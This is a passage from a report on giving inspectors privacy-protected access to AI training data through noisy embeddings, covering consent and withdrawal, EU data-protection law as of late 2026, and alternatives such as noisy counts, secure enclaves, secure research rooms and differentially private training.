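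These studies concerned ordinary differential privacy, where ε alone determines the odds. For noisy embeddings, an accurate consent form would have to describe a particular attack. At σ = 0.2, it could include the warning that someone who stole your vector and had a list of 1,000 messages, including yours, would pick yours about 88 times in 100. Many people would probably refuse consent after reading that. The form should also mention that a better-informed thief might have a list of only two messages, which would make yours easier to pick out.

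Contributors also can't consent on behalf of the other people who appear in their messages.

The promise to let contributors withdraw is the hardest to keep. The DSK points out that an organisation can delete individual entries from a vector database, which it can't do with what a language model has learned. But someone has to know which entry belongs to the person withdrawing, and a list linking names to vectors would be useful to a thief. The custodian could instead attach a random code to each vector and give the code only to the contributor, who presents it when she wants her data removed. Copies the inspector has already downloaded need deleting separately, and published copies can't be recalled. The model itself is the larger problem because, according to the EDPB, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with present techniques.

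### Linking the vectors to the training run

A developer could train on one collection and show the inspector another. The methods described in the previous section can prove that a program added noise, but they can't show whether the developer trained on that text.

Contributors can check that the vectors came from their texts, but not that the developer trained on those texts or used nothing else. If 100 contributors use their codes to find their vectors, embed their texts again and compare the two, the average score should be about 1. At σ = 0.5 the error in that average is only 0.05, so vectors made from other texts would be obvious, because their average would be near 0.2. At σ = 2.8 it would take about 1,000 contributors to get an error of 0.09.

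Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check a model's training. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier can rerun parts of the training, and can also test whether a saved copy does unusually well on the text it had just seen, as models briefly do. Both checks use the original text, so the verifier would have to see everything that the noise was meant to hide. To keep the text private, the checks would have to run in secure hardware, and an inspector with access to such hardware has little need for noisy vectors.

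### European law in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. A custodian that could call its vectors anonymous would therefore have far fewer duties, including when contributors withdraw. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft on 7 July, set out how to decide whether data are anonymous. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

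Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to a consultancy, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set aside an earlier ruling in the agency's favour. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that whether coded data are personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. But the agency still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them. A custodian would likewise have to name the inspector as a recipient, even if the vectors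 were anonymous in the inspector's hands.

Noisy embeddings often wouldn't be anonymous for the inspector. An inspector working on the developer's behalf must treat the vectors as personal data if they are personal for the developer, who has the text. An independent auditor is judged by what it could do itself, but a contract forbidding it to rebuild the text doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The case for anonymity is weaker still for a regulator with the power to demand the text. The EDPB considers a legal right to get additional information a means "reasonably likely to be used", so the vectors would probably be personal data for that regulator. The EDPB also says that the abilities of rogue employees and criminals may matter.

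Under the draft's three technical tests, data can safely count as anonymous if they contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, nobody can link them to other records about the same person, and nobody can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about a person from them. Data that fail a test require further analysis but are not automatically considered personal.

Sentence vectors at σ = 0.1 would do badly under the EDPB's draft, which expects attacks to work best on records with many detailed attributes, because each vector has hundreds. A message that the recipient kept, or that its author also posted elsewhere, would be easy to link to its vector. Merely showing that someone belongs to a collection can disclose something about them. The draft's example is a rowing club, but showing that someone is a client of a debt-advice charity would reveal much more. The whole collection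 is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so an average such as the limit of 68 bits is not enough. The board also warns that noisy data "may leak information in unexpected ways" and advises holders to reassess the risk periodically. Wang and colleagues' denoising attack, published a month later, shows why reassessment is needed.

Strong noise has a better chance. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack guesses one employee's salary correctly, but the attacker can't tell which guess is right, and the board does not count this as a breach. At σ = 2.8, an attacker with 1,000 candidates would be in nearly the same position. The board also suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on a person's data by comparing results computed with and without that person's records. Ordinary differential privacy is defined by almost the same comparison, so statistics released under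 it should do well on this test.

Two German publications address embeddings directly. In BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, the Bavarian data protection commissioner advises public bodies that vectors made from personal data are as a rule still personal data, because similarity searches allow conclusions about the content. The commissioner also wants them to prevent reconstruction from the database. The DSK notes that nobody can trace exactly what a stored embedding means, but considers that organisations can as a rule still tell people what personal data the database holds about them, and correct or delete it. In the systems it describes, the database stores the text alongside the vectors. Both documents concern embeddings without noise, and no regulator seems to have ruled on noisy ones.

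The trained model may be personal data as well. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries, even unintentionally. Regulators have to judge this case by case. Showing an inspector noisy vectors has no effect on either risk.

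The scheme can still be legal even if the vectors aren't anonymous, because consent can be a lawful basis for processing personal data. But the custodian needs to protect the vectors, answer requests about them and delete them when a contributor withdraws. It also shouldn't tell people that the vectors are anonymous if someone could still identify contributors, which the EDPB specifically warns against.

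The rules may change, because in October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their position on a package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data. The campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that the position creates "massive loopholes for AI". The Council still has to negotiate the text with the European Parliament.

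The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must list the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies list 5% or 1,000 domains. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The summary describes sources, not individual documents, and outsiders get no access to the data to check it. The EDPB's draft on scraping goes a little further and recommends a searchable list of the web addresses and collection dates, which would let anyone see whether the developer has disclosed using the patients' forum.

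### Other ways to let an inspector in

A custodian with the clean text can answer most of the inspector's questions by counting and adding noise to the count. If each person contributed at most 12 messages and the custodian publishes each count with ε = 1 per person, the noise has a standard deviation of about 17 messages.

| Question, for a million messages | Noisy vectors at ε = 10 | Noisy count at ε = 1 per person |
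|---|---|---|
| How many are medical? | within about 9,000 | within about 17 |
| How many of the 1,000 sensitive messages are there? | no useful answer | within about 17 |
| How many are duplicates? | no useful answer | within about 17 |
| How many of the forum's 10,000 posts are there? | no useful answer | within about 17 |
| Is this one document there? | no | no |

The counts are far more accurate, and their guarantee is much stronger. It covers everything a person contributed and lets the odds shift by a factor of at most 2.7, whereas the guarantee for the vectors covers a single message and allows a factor of e²⁰. Four counts together have an ε of 4 by composition, so the inspector must choose the questions carefully. The last row is the same for both methods because differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one document is present. But with counts, the inspector can't explore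 the data freely and must rely on the custodian to count honestly.

Companies already use something like this on text. Anthropic's Clio system (2024) uses embeddings to group users' conversations by subject and shows Anthropic staff only summaries of groups above a minimum size. A language model writes the summaries and is told to leave out private details. Clio gives no formal privacy guarantee and was built for Anthropic's own use, but an outside inspector could receive the same kind of report.

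Running the inspector's program in secure hardware would reduce the need to trust the custodian. The program reads the clean text in an enclave and releases only the answers. Because it could also search for a single document, both sides have to agree on the questions in advance. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute as a way for a company to keep its model secret and a tester to keep its questions secret. The trial used a small public model and public questions as stand-ins, and it tested a model, not training data. But in October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. Their attack needs physical access to the server, which a developer has in its own data centre.

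Secure rooms without special hardware are older and better tested. OpenSAFELY lets medical researchers in England study the records of nearly everyone registered with a family doctor. They write their programs on dummy data, the programs run where the records are, and staff check the results before release. A public log records every program. The one prominent inspection of training data took place in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper's lawyers and experts searched the data on two virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. An inspector who depends on the developer's computers needs a copy of the logs that the developer can't delete.

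Differentially private training limits what the finished model can reveal about contributors, which giving an inspector noisy vectors doesn't do. The developer limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise to every update. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a model with a billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google said its abilities were similar to those of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence, not each person, so someone whose story appears in many sequences has less protection. This kind of training also doesn't help an inspector learn what the data contain.

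Synthetic data, new text that a model writes to resemble the original, would let an inspector read ordinary sentences and get a general sense of the collection. It can't show that the developer excluded something from the training data, because the generator may have failed to reproduce it. The EDPB considers that synthetic data, like AI models, may allow conclusions about real people, so this text needs its own privacy guarantee. Differential privacy can provide one, but adding more noise during the generator's training makes its text reflect less of the rare material, which is usually what the inspector is looking for.
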